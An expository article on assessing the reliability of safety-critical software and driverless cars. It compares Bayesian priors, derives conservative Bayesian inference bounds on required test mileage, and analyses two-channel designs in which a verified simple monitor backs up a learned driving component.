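Many analysts avoid the problem by using a standard prior that is supposed to express no opinion. The most common is the uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over every pfd from 0 to 1. Its results look reassuring because they are close to those of the classical method. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculated how many failure-free demands would support 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³. They got 4,602 with the uniform prior and 4,603 with the classical method.

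A uniform prior is a definite and strange opinion, because it implies 90% confidence that the system fails on more than one demand in ten. For a driverless car, it gives about one chance in 92 million that the fatal accident rate per mile is as low as the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The main alternative is the Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance recommends. Its inventor designed it to give the same answer whether the analyst works with a probability, its logarithm or its square root. It puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does, and gives the same car about one chance in 15,000 of being as safe as a human driver by this measure.

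No engineer who thought a car this unlikely to be safe would put it on a public road. A long enough record without failures eventually outweighs either prior. Showing at 95% confidence that the car is as safe as human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death under the uniform prior, as in Kalra and Paddock's classical calculation, and about 176 million under the Jeffreys prior. The choice between two supposedly neutral priors therefore changes the amount of testing required by about 100 million miles.

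The gap between the uniform and Jeffreys priors narrows as failures accumulate. Zhao and colleagues calculated the mileage needed for two other claims about fatal accidents. With one recorded death, the requirement was 1.15 billion miles under the uniform prior and 0.95 billion under the Jeffreys prior. With 43 deaths, the figures were 6.40 and 6.33 billion. Statisticians' usual reassurance that the data will outweigh the prior holds when there are dozens of failures, but a safety-critical system is not supposed to have that many.

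A third candidate treats each power of ten as equally likely, so a rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ is as probable as one between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. Engineers often think about failure rates this way. But the powers of ten below any rate go on forever, so the analyst has to choose a lower limit. Suppose the prior runs from 1 failure per hour down to 10⁻¹². After 10,000 failure-free hours, the probability that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ is 39%. If the prior runs down to 10⁻¹⁵ instead, the same test gives 56%, and the analyst probably chose the lower limit without much thought.

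Such priors begin by expecting a bad system, but a prior's average is a poor guide to how cautious it is. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) began with the uniform prior and three claims about future operation, such as a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. Each claim required 4,602 failure-free demands. They then kept only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of pfd, for example below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Within each range, they placed the probability where it most weakened the claim. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 52,000 demands, roughly ten times as many. The uniform prior spreads most of its probability over very unreliable systems, which a few thousand failure-free demands rule out. The worst-case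 arrangement puts that probability on systems only slightly too unreliable for the claim, which often get through that many demands without failing.

### Whether a strong prior assumes the conclusion

If an assessor has to be 98.999% confident before a test to be 99% confident after it, a critic can fairly say that the test was a formality. For a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the arithmetic supports this criticism. Littlewood and Strigini were themselves suspicious of strong priors in 1993. They thought that software engineering had a long history of making bold claims for particular development methods on little evidence, and they insisted that strong prior beliefs have a scientific foundation.

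Leaving out the prior does not solve the problem, however. Strigini and Fenton point out that classical confidence is the same for a program by leading professionals and one by unskilled amateurs if both have passed the same tests, because it doesn't account for where a system came from. Almost anyone would trust the professionals' program more, and a prior is a way to state how much more and why. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, quotes aviation industry guidance that sets no numerical limit on the probability of software errors, because no available method could support one to the level required. Authorities have nevertheless approved aircraft whose developers followed the recommended practices, in effect relying on a strong prior that nobody had written down.

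Writing the prior down can also let everyone see that it is wrong. Successes hardly change a strong belief in ultra-high reliability, but a failure does. After a failure, the rule for separate rates multiplies each probability by λ as well as by e^(−λt), which divides the odds of 10⁻⁹ against 10⁻⁷ by 100. An assessor who was 99% confident in the lower rate would drop to about 50%. If the assessor had also given a rate of 10⁻³ a probability of one in 10,000, a failure after 100 hours would raise that probability to about 98%. The assessor does have to give bad systems some probability, because a prior that gives them none assumes its conclusion: no test result can raise a probability of zero.

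Reviewers can challenge a prior before any failure occurs. They can't see a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by inspecting a program, but they can examine a claim that a small program has no fault of a certain kind, and may find one. According to the *Guidelines*, a zero probability of failure is implausible for complex software but may be a reasonable belief for simple, well-developed software. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method for working out how much confidence a safety argument deserves from the way it breaks its main claim into smaller ones. A critic who rejects the final figure can then say which smaller claim is wrong.

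This does not protect against experts who are sincerely overconfident. Littlewood cites research finding that even physicists tended to be too sure of their estimates of physical constants. Good outcomes are not a reliable check either. The safety records of recent airliners had borne out the claims made before they entered service, but equally competent engineers had built Ariane 5, the European rocket that a software fault destroyed on its first flight in 1996. Littlewood distinguishes achieving high reliability from knowing about it in advance. An airliner may have a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ even though nobody had good grounds for saying so when it first carried passengers.

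If the evidence supports only a weak prior, the calculation will give a weak result, and more testing may not help. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when test outcomes may be correlated, a longer series of successes can reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. It recommends gathering enough other evidence before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that finding limited grounds for confidence is "a benefit, not a defect" of the probabilistic approach. They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no software can support a claim better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system and the evidence for it.

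A weak result can change what a developer or regulator does. At Sizewell B, according to Littlewood, the experts who assessed the computerised protection system agreed that the evidence supported a pfd of only 10⁻³, not the 10⁻⁴ originally required. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that 10⁻³ was good enough.

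## Updating conservatively from a partly stated prior

In the Sizewell B assessment, the assessors seem to have reasoned partly that, since they were reasonably confident the protection system's pfd was better than 10⁻⁴, claiming only 10⁻³ was cautious enough that they could treat it as the true value in calculations for the whole plant. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, developed the first version of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to examine whether such reasoning is ever sound. In this version, the assessor states only one or two beliefs and updates with the worst prior that satisfies them.

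### One belief and the next demand

Bishop and colleagues imagined an expert who will say only that the pfd is at most ε with probability θ. A wider safety case needs the probability that the system fails on its next demand, which is the mean of the expert's distribution for the pfd. Before any testing, the highest mean that fits the expert's belief is easy to find. The probability θ all sits at ε, the top of its range, and the remaining 1 − θ sits at a pfd of 1, meaning a system that always fails. The mean is then

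θε + (1 − θ).

The doubt, 1 − θ, is added in full to the result, which can therefore never be smaller than 1 − θ. To use 10⁻³ as the true pfd, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁴.

Testing improves matters quickly, because a system that always fails cannot pass a single test. After n demands without a failure, the worst prior still has θ at ε, but the rest moves down from 1 to some lower pfd. If that pfd is very high, the tests have nearly ruled it out. If it is close to ε, it hardly raises the mean. The most damaging value lies in between, at a little over 1/n. Bishop and colleagues calculated the resulting worst-case means for ε = 0.0005:

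| Demands without a failure | Worst-case mean pfd, θ = 90% | Worst-case mean pfd, θ = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

After 50 successful demands, an expert who began 99% sure that the probability of failure on demand was no higher than 0.0005 can use 0.00057 in the wider safety case. Further successful tests bring this figure closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the worst-case prior gives no probability to values below 0.0005.

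### Confidence in a required bound

A regulator may instead want to know how confident the assessor is that the failure rate is within a required bound p. Cars also have accidents, and the published versions of CBI all assumed a record without failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, solved the problem for a bound and for any number of failures. Their assessor makes two statements about the unknown rate X:

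Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ f) = 1.

The first gives the prior confidence θ that the developers have met the engineering goal ε. The second sets a floor f, the lowest failure rate the system could have. For a driverless car, Zhao and colleagues use a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ fatal accidents per mile, since a tyre or an engine may fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect. The assessor does not specify how the probability is spread between f and ε, or above ε.

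In the main example, the developers aim to make the car a hundred times safer than human drivers, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The assessor is 90% confident that they have succeeded, and wants to show that the pfm is no higher than the human rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Three people could agree on all of this and still disagree about the remaining 10%, the case where the car misses the goal. The first thinks that such a car would still be safer than a human driver, the second that its pfm would be 10⁻⁷, and the third that it would be only just worse than a human driver. After 69 million miles without a fatal accident, their confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is 100%, 99.99% and 95% respectively. The CBI answer is 95%, because no prior that fits the two statements gives a lower figure.

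The proof has three steps. First, divide the possible rates into those up to ε, those between ε and p, and those above p. However the probability is spread within one of these ranges, some single point in the range would have the same effect on the result if it held all of that range's probability. Any prior, however complicated, is therefore equivalent to one with three points. Second, the middle point satisfies the claim, so moving its probability to the point above p always lowers the confidence. This leaves probability θ at some rate x₁, no higher than ε, and 1 − θ at some rate x₃ above p. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the system is within the bound are then

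c / (1 − c) = [θ / (1 − θ)] × [x₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ] / [x₃ᵏ(1 − x₃)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

The third step places the two points where they make these odds lowest. This means choosing the acceptable rate x₁ that makes the test record least likely and the unacceptable rate x₃ that makes it most likely. A record with no failures is always more likely at a lower rate, so the worst x₁ is the highest one allowed, ε, and the worst x₃ is the lowest, just above p.

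### Mileage without a fatal accident

With no failures and very small rates, the odds simplify to

c / (1 − c) = [θ / (1 − θ)] × e^((p − ε)n),

and taking logarithms gives the number of miles required:

n = ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p − ε).

The numerator depends on how far the odds have to move and the denominator on how different the two rates are, and the floor no longer appears in either.

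A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and a posterior confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The assessor therefore needs ln(19/9) / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles without a fatal accident. A car at the engineering goal would drive that far without one 99% of the time, and a car just worse than a human driver would do so 47% of the time. Such a record is about twice as likely from the car at the goal, which is enough to raise the odds from 9 to 19. With a prior confidence of only 10%, the assessor needs 476 million miles.

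| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles for 95% confidence | Miles for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 629 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 426 million |
| 80% | 144 million | 297 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 222 million |
| 95% | 0 | 153 million |
| Classical method, no prior | 275 million | 423 million |

Zhao and colleagues show that using prior evidence cuts the required mileage from 275 million to 69 million miles. But the assessor was already 90% confident before the first mile, and the 69 million miles raise that to 95%. An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost exactly the classical mileage, so the whole saving comes from the prior.

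The reduction in test miles also shrinks as the claim approaches the engineering goal, because the test must distinguish two nearly equal rates. With 90% prior confidence, a claim of twice ε needs 6.9 billion miles, about half the classical figure. A claim 10% above ε needs 69 billion miles, nearly three times the classical figure.

No amount of testing can support a claim below ε. If p is lower than ε, the assessor's statements allow all of the probability θ to lie between p and ε, where the car meets the engineering goal but misses the required bound, so the worst-case confidence is zero. The earlier target of 10⁻¹⁰ is about 8% below this ε, so these beliefs cannot support it. An assessor who could defend 90% prior confidence in 10⁻¹¹ would need 8.3 billion fatality-free miles to claim 10⁻¹⁰ with 95% confidence. At Waymo's recent pace, that would take around 40 years, compared with 150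 for the classical test.

In aviation, an assessor with 90% prior confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour still needs 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% confident in 10⁻⁹. By the same calculation, a protection system with a goal of 10⁻⁴ and a required pfd of 10⁻³ needs 830 failure-free demands, compared with about 3,000 by the classical method. A test rig that takes a minute per demand would finish those 830 in 14 hours. CBI reduces the testing by the same proportion in both cases, but only the protection system's test is short enough to be practical.

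### What a fatal accident costs

When the record includes a failure, the lowest rates no longer explain it best. A car with a pfm of 10⁻¹⁵ would almost certainly never kill anyone in a few hundred million miles, so a death is strong evidence against that rate. To make the good car explain the record as badly as possible, the worst prior now moves the probability θ from ε all the way down to the floor. For records of practical length, the requirement becomes approximately

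n = {k ln(p / f) + ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)]} / (p − f).

For a claim of human-level safety with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, each death adds about 1.5 billion miles.

Zhao and colleagues worked through two cases with a prior confidence of 90%. Supporting a claimed fatality rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile after one death requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Supporting a rate of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, which is 20% better than human drivers, requires 78.9 billion miles after 43 deaths, compared with 6.40 billion under a uniform prior. They also list a classical figure of 4.97 billion miles for the second case, but that distance would support only the easier claim that the rate is below that of human drivers.

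A requirement of 78.9 billion miles is hard to accept as sensible. Forty-three deaths in that distance is a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, sixteen times better than the claim. The requirement is so high because the worst prior puts all its probability on two possibilities, a car that kills someone every 10¹⁵ miles and one that is just worse than the bound. Nobody who had seen 43 deaths would take the first seriously, but the assessor's two statements don't rule it out. The exact value of the floor made no difference without failures, but it matters a great deal once there are some. Raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² reduces the requirement in the one-death case from 3.88 to 2.2 billion miles.

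Zhao and colleagues also considered a company whose car has its first fatal accident after many miles without one. The company finds no design fault, attributes the death to bad luck and asks to continue testing. If the death comes just after the 69 million miles, the worst-case confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver falls from 95% to about two in a million. Returning to 95% would take another 1.5 billion miles without a death. Waymo's record already includes one fatal crash, so on these assumptions it would need about 1.56 billion miles in total, compared with 435 million by the classical method.

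The penalty does not simply rise with the length of the clean record. The table uses the same formulas, goal, floor and prior confidence.

| Miles before the death | Bound they supported at 95% | Further miles needed to support it again |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 billion |
| 840 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 14 billion |
| 20 billion | 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 66 billion |
| 98 billion | 1.17 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.9 billion |

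A longer clean record supports a tighter bound, which takes more miles to restore after a death. The figure falls in the last row because the worst-case prior changes again. In a little over 100 billion miles, a car at the engineering goal ε would have about twelve fatal accidents on average. A record with only one death is then less likely at ε than at the floor, so the worst-case prior moves the probability θ back to ε. A death is almost as likely at ε as at a bound just above it, so it barely changes the odds between them. For still longer records, the extra distance needed after one death levels off at 1/ε, about 9.2 billion miles.

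The answer can also depend on whether the assessor knows what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, applied the same goal, floor and prior confidence to a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a car carry out its planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. The distinction is irrelevant as long as the monitor makes no mistakes. But if the assessor has set a floor only for the two kinds of failure combined, the stated beliefs allow a prior in which a good monitor never intervenes needlessly and fails only in the other way. Under that prior, one needless intervention rules out the possibility that the monitor is good, and no number of later successes can restore any confidence that it is.

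If the assessor can justify a separate floor for each kind of failure, confidence can recover, but slowly. After about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and one mistake, the monitor needs roughly 10¹³ more correct decisions, a thousand times as many as an analysis that counts all failures alike would require. That simpler analysis is too optimistic even though it also uses a worst-case prior. Salako and Muhammad conclude that the guarantee of conservatism holds only for the evidence and the statistical model used in the calculation. They give the same explanation for Popov's earlier finding that CBI was sometimes more optimistic about a car than an analysis that accounted for its different operating modes.

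### A prior that is worst for one question only

Using the same worst-case prior for every question about a system is a mistake, and the resulting error can be enormous. In the driverless car example, with 90% confidence in the engineering goal and only 1,000 miles driven without a fatal accident, two priors, each the worst for one question, give the following results.

| Where the prior puts the other 10% | Confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver | Expected pfm |
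|---|---|---|
| Just above 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the worst case for confidence | 90.0% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| At about 10⁻³, the worst case for the expected pfm | 96.2% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

Confidence in a bound takes no account of how far an unacceptable car exceeds it, so the most damaging doubt is the mildest one, which a test can hardly detect. The expected pfm depends heavily on severity, and the doubt that damages it most is the most severe one that could plausibly have survived the test. An assessor who used the second prior to judge confidence would conclude that the car had reached 95% confidence within 1,000 miles, when the correct figure is 69 million. Using the first prior for the expected pfm would understate it by a factor of more than 30,000.

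Such errors are always optimistic. The correct worst case is the least favourable result that the stated beliefs allow, so any other prior that fits those beliefs gives a result at least as good. Bishop and colleagues warned in 2011 that a prior that is conservative for one measure will generally not be conservative for another, and Zhao and colleagues illustrated the error in both directions. Each new question therefore needs its own theorem, or at least its own search for the worst case. Zhao and colleagues needed new proofs in 2020 to extend the method to a second version of the car or a second city, and so did Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) to extend it to changing seasons in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*.

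### Any number of beliefs

The 2025 paper by Salako and Muhammad replaces the separate theorems with a general solution for one common question, how likely a program is to handle its next m demands without a failure. The assessor divides the possible pfds, from 0 to 1, into any number of intervals and gives a probability for each. The worst prior again puts each interval's probability at a single point. If the program has not failed, one pfd lowers the prediction most, and the worst prior puts each interval's probability as close to it as the interval allows, at the top end of intervals below that pfd and the bottom end of intervals above it. If the program has failed, there is also a pfd that raises the prediction most, because it is high enough to make the failures plausible and low enough to make future success likely. The worst prior moves nearby probability away from that pfd.

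Their comparison with the uniform prior, described earlier for a record without failures, also covers programs that have failed. The table shows how many demands a program must have handled before an assessor can claim a 99% chance that it will handle the next 46 correctly. For the worst case, the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

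| Failures so far | Total demands, uniform prior | Total demands, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 4 | 23,107 | 123,607 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

As the number of failures grows, the worst case falls from ten times the uniform prior's figure and levels off at about five times. The uniform and Jeffreys figures converge, as the earlier comparison showed, but the gap between the worst case and the uniform figure does not close.

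Salako and Muhammad also found that a single failure reduces the worst-case prediction to zero for an assessor with only two intervals. Suppose the assessor says only "I am 90% sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴". The 90% may all be at a pfd of exactly zero, which one failure rules out. The other 10% may be arbitrarily close to a pfd of 1, where the program has almost no chance of handling the next 46 demands. The worst-case prediction is therefore zero, even if the program has also handled a million demands correctly.

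In the driverless-car calculations, the floor prevents this by ruling out a rate of zero. In the general version, the assessor needs at least three intervals, with evidence that the program is probably very good but not perfect. The upper end of the middle interval must also be low enough. For the 46-demand claim, if it is above a pfd of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, no amount of testing after a failure will be sufficient.

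### Whether the method is too pessimistic

Bishop and colleagues thought their result was too conservative in one respect. After a very long run without failures, most experts would believe that the pfd was well below ε, but they could never reach that conclusion with this method. The expert could add a second belief about some much lower pfd, but people are notoriously bad at judging such small probabilities. Bishop and colleagues thought experts would be more comfortable saying that a very simple system may have no faults at all, so they worked out a version of CBI for that belief.

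A more basic objection is that nobody holds a two-point prior, and nobody could hold all the ones that CBI uses. An ordinary Bayesian chooses a prior and keeps it whatever the tests show. In CBI, the worst prior depends on the results. It places the good car at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ before the first death and at 10⁻¹⁵ after it. Salako and Muhammad accept that an assessor could not choose to be this sceptical in advance, but argue in defence that someone with the same evidence *could* have held the worst prior, and that this person's remaining doubts would be justified. This is a good reason for a regulator to care about the result, since it identifies doubts that the evidence has not resolved. It is a weaker reason for anyone to adopt the result as their own opinion, as the case with 43 deaths shows.

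Salako and Muhammad call it "misguided" to complain that a confidence of zero is absurd for a program with a long record of success. The result is only as pessimistic as the assessor's limited statements allow, and an assessor who dislikes it can look for evidence to support another statement. They show that as the intervals become narrower and more numerous, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

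One extra belief can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the assessor of the driverless car can also show that half of the 10% doubt concerns gross faults, which would cause a fatal accident more than once in a million miles. A few million miles are enough to rule out nearly all such faults, so the distance needed for 95% confidence in human-level safety falls from 69 million miles to about 5.4 million. But the assessor must base the extra belief on evidence about how such systems fail, not on a wish to shorten the test.

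CBI is cautious about everything the assessor leaves unstated, but it assumes the stated θ and ε are correct. If the assessor claims 90% prior confidence, the 69 million miles give a worst-case confidence of 95%. If the evidence justifies only 80% prior confidence, the same mileage gives 89%, and if it justifies 50%, the mileage gives 68%. Salako and Muhammad suggest letting assessors state a range for each probability instead of a single figure. For the driverless car without failures, the lowest θ in the range would then determine the required mileage.

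## How a verified subsystem without machine learning supports a claim about the whole

The 90% prior confidence in the driverless-car example has to come from evidence that exists before the car has driven many miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a verified safety subsystem could provide this evidence. The subsystem can justify strong confidence in the whole car only if the assessor also has good reason to believe that it can handle the dangers the learned component creates.

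### A simple monitor around a learned driver

The learned component does all the ordinary driving. A much simpler program, preferably with its own sensors, checks whether the car is about to enter a dangerous state, such as being too close to an obstacle to stop in time. If so, it overrides the learned component and brakes.

Engineers used this arrangement long before machine learning. At Sizewell B, the reactor could be shut down by either a computerised protection system, which ran about 100,000 lines of code, or a hard-wired system that did not depend on software. The problem of assessing that pair led to the main theoretical result on such designs, in Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). The paper also describes aircraft guidelines under which a function that needs Level A development assurance, the strictest level, can combine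 a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor, so that the most expensive checking goes into the smaller part.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes safety monitors as common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and Zhao and colleagues report that makers of driverless cars use them extensively. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a monitor in which one sensor may use machine learning. The guards, which decide whether the vehicle is leaving its permitted limits, may not use it because it could make their behaviour impossible to verify.

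*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a recent research example. A neural network, LMDrive, drives the car by turning sensor data and written instructions into a planned path. A monitor compares the path with the current navigation command and, if they conflict, hands control to a rule-based planner. The experiment ran in a simulator that gave the planner a detailed map and the true positions of other road users, which no real car has. The monitor also checks only for conflicts with the command, so it can catch a left turn when the command was to turn right, but not a car that follows its route into a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

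### What verification is evidence for

Suppose reviewers prove that a monitor's program commands braking whenever an obstacle is within stopping distance. If the proof is sound, it covers rare inputs as well as common ones, so the program has no fault of this kind. If the proof is unsound, perhaps because the reviewers wrote down the wrong property, the program might fail on one demand in ten or one in a billion. The reviewers can estimate how likely they are to have made such a mistake, but they have no basis for converting that estimate into a pfd such as 10⁻⁶.

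The natural measure of their work is therefore the probability of perfection, meaning the chance that the program contains no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, credit Rushby with observing that the usual assurance process for aircraft software is best understood as gathering evidence of perfection. In their view, anyone who claims a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour seems to concede that the system has faults, and people may not believe so small a number. A claim of perfection can rest on a design simple enough for its developers to have got it right.

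A monitor can be perfect without being correct, for example if it writes the wrong date in its log but the error never affects braking. It can also meet every written requirement and still be imperfect, if the requirements leave out a danger it was supposed to handle. According to Littlewood and Rushby, if the final verification or testing finds even one relevant fault, the developer has to replace the whole channel, because repairing the fault does not restore the claim of perfection.

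*On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) distinguishes two meanings of "probability of perfection". One is the proportion of perfect programs among all those that comparable teams would produce for the same task by the same process. The other is an assessor's confidence that one particular program is perfect. The proportion is a fact about the process, though nobody knows it exactly. The assessor's confidence is a belief that can change with evidence about the program.

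### Multiplying a pfd by a probability of imperfection

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Either can make the plant safe, so the system fails only when both fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails. Littlewood and Rushby's bound follows in three lines:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

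The first line is an inequality because it comes from assuming the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's probability of failure on a random demand is at most 10⁻⁵.

The third line looks like the multiplication that was invalid for two separately written versions. In the earlier example, one version's failure shows that the demand is hard, which raises the other's chance of failure from 0.001 to 0.1. The probability that both fail is the product of their pfds plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both. In that example, the product is 10⁻⁶ and the covariance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, so nearly all of the risk comes from the covariance, which assessors generally cannot estimate.

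Whether B is perfect was settled before the current demand arrived and does not change between demands. Learning that B is *imperfect* therefore gives no information about the current demand, and A's chance of failure stays at 0.001. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, compare this to drawing from two urns, one holding all possible demands and the other holding all the programs that B's developers might have written. The program drawn has no influence on which demand is drawn.

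The bound also works for systems that run continuously, with a failure rate in place of A's pfd. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply it to computers that must finish each calculation by a deadline. Engineers measure how long the full-function channel takes and use mathematical analysis to show that a stripped-down second channel never misses a deadline. If the first channel misses one deadline in 1,000 hours and the analysis has a 1% chance of being wrong, both channels miss the same deadline at most once in 100,000 hours on average.

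In the example where A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the figure of 10⁻⁵ averages over two cases. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and design faults never cause the system to fail, but if B is imperfect, the system's pfd may be as high as 10⁻³. The average is the right figure for predicting failure on the next demand. However, an assessor can be only 99% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁵, and a lower pfd for A would not raise that confidence until A met the bound by itself.

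### When both numbers are uncertain

The proof assumes that the assessor knows A's pfd and B's probability of imperfection. In practice the assessor has only beliefs about both, and those beliefs may be linked even though the events are not. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the task, which would cast doubt on B too.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developers understood the task, in which case A's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and B's probability of imperfection is 1%. Otherwise A's pfd is 10⁻² and B's probability of imperfection is 50%. The averages are about 0.0011 for A and 0.059 for B, and their product is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying within each case before averaging gives the correct figure of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is nearly eight times higher.

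Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is a fault above the level of the channels, such as a misread requirement or a shared mechanism. They put all of that doubt into one number, C, and assume that if such a fault exists, the system fails on every demand. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect),

where the last two probabilities now leave shared faults aside. With C at 10⁻⁵, a pfd of 10⁻³ for A and a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ reduces the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total is still slightly above 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends 10⁻⁵ as the limit for claims about shared faults, so on this reasoning no amount of work on the separate channels could have justified the 10⁻⁹ originally claimed for the EPR. Littlewood and Rushby thought the true probability of a shared fault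 might be much lower, perhaps 10⁻⁷, and that their simplification might be too crude for ultra-high reliability.

Another method, which Littlewood and Rushby summarize as "multiply the claims and add the doubts", needs no assumption about how the assessor's beliefs about A and B are linked. If an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's probability of failure is below 10⁻⁸.

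The drawback appears when a wider safety case needs an average pfd instead of a confidence level. Zhao and colleagues' 2017 paper considers an assessor who is 95% confident that A's pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is no worse than 1%. The worst-case average for the system is 0.05, because the two 5% doubts might coincide and nothing limits how bad the channels would then be. If the assessor is also certain that A's pfd is no worse than 10⁻³ and B's probability of imperfection is no worse than 10%, the worst-case average falls to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶. Both extra beliefs are quite modest, but together they reduce the average by a factor of nearly 10,000.

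### Almost perfect is easier to test

A perfect program and one that fails once in 10¹⁵ demands will both pass any test that anyone could run. If the assessor cannot rule out such a small probability of failure on demand, the worst-case confidence in perfection need not rise at all, even after an unlimited number of successes.

Zhao and colleagues therefore call a channel quasi-perfect if its pfd is below some very small threshold δ. They suggest choosing δ so that a failure is unlikely over the whole life of the system. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of surviving all 100 if its pfd is 10⁻⁴, so 10⁻⁴ may be close enough to perfection for one reactor. The bound on the system's probability of failure becomes

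δ × P(B is quasi-perfect) + P(A fails) × P(B is not quasi-perfect).

Setting δ to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's result. A positive δ adds a small amount to the bound, but lets successful tests count in B's favour. In one illustration, δ is 10⁻⁶, A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and the assessor initially assigns a probability of about 90% to B being perfect and 7% to B's pfd being above 0.0014. The bounds in the last column hold with at least 85% confidence.

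| Demands B has handled without failure | Chance that B is not quasi-perfect, at most | System pfd, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The early tests expose gross faults. Further tests then add almost no confidence until the number of demands reaches several times 1/δ, for the same reason that the rule of three requires 3/p. Quasi-perfection therefore makes testing useful for a simple channel that a computer can exercise millions of times, but most of the confidence must still come from verification.

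### False alarms

A monitor can also fail by acting when it should not. For a missed danger to cause harm, the main channel must go wrong first, which is rare. A false alarm can happen at any moment. Littlewood and Rushby derive a bound for each kind of failure in a design where a monitor watches a working channel:

rate of missed dangers ≤ shared faults + main channel's failure rate × P(monitor can miss a danger)

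rate of false alarms ≤ shared faults + false-alarm rate of a faulty monitor × P(monitor can raise a false alarm).

The risk from each kind of failure is its rate multiplied by the loss it causes. They thought a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monitor can miss a danger would already be very useful. If false alarms cause large losses, the chance that the monitor can raise one might have to be one in a million, although a higher chance could be acceptable if successful testing showed that even a faulty monitor would rarely do so.

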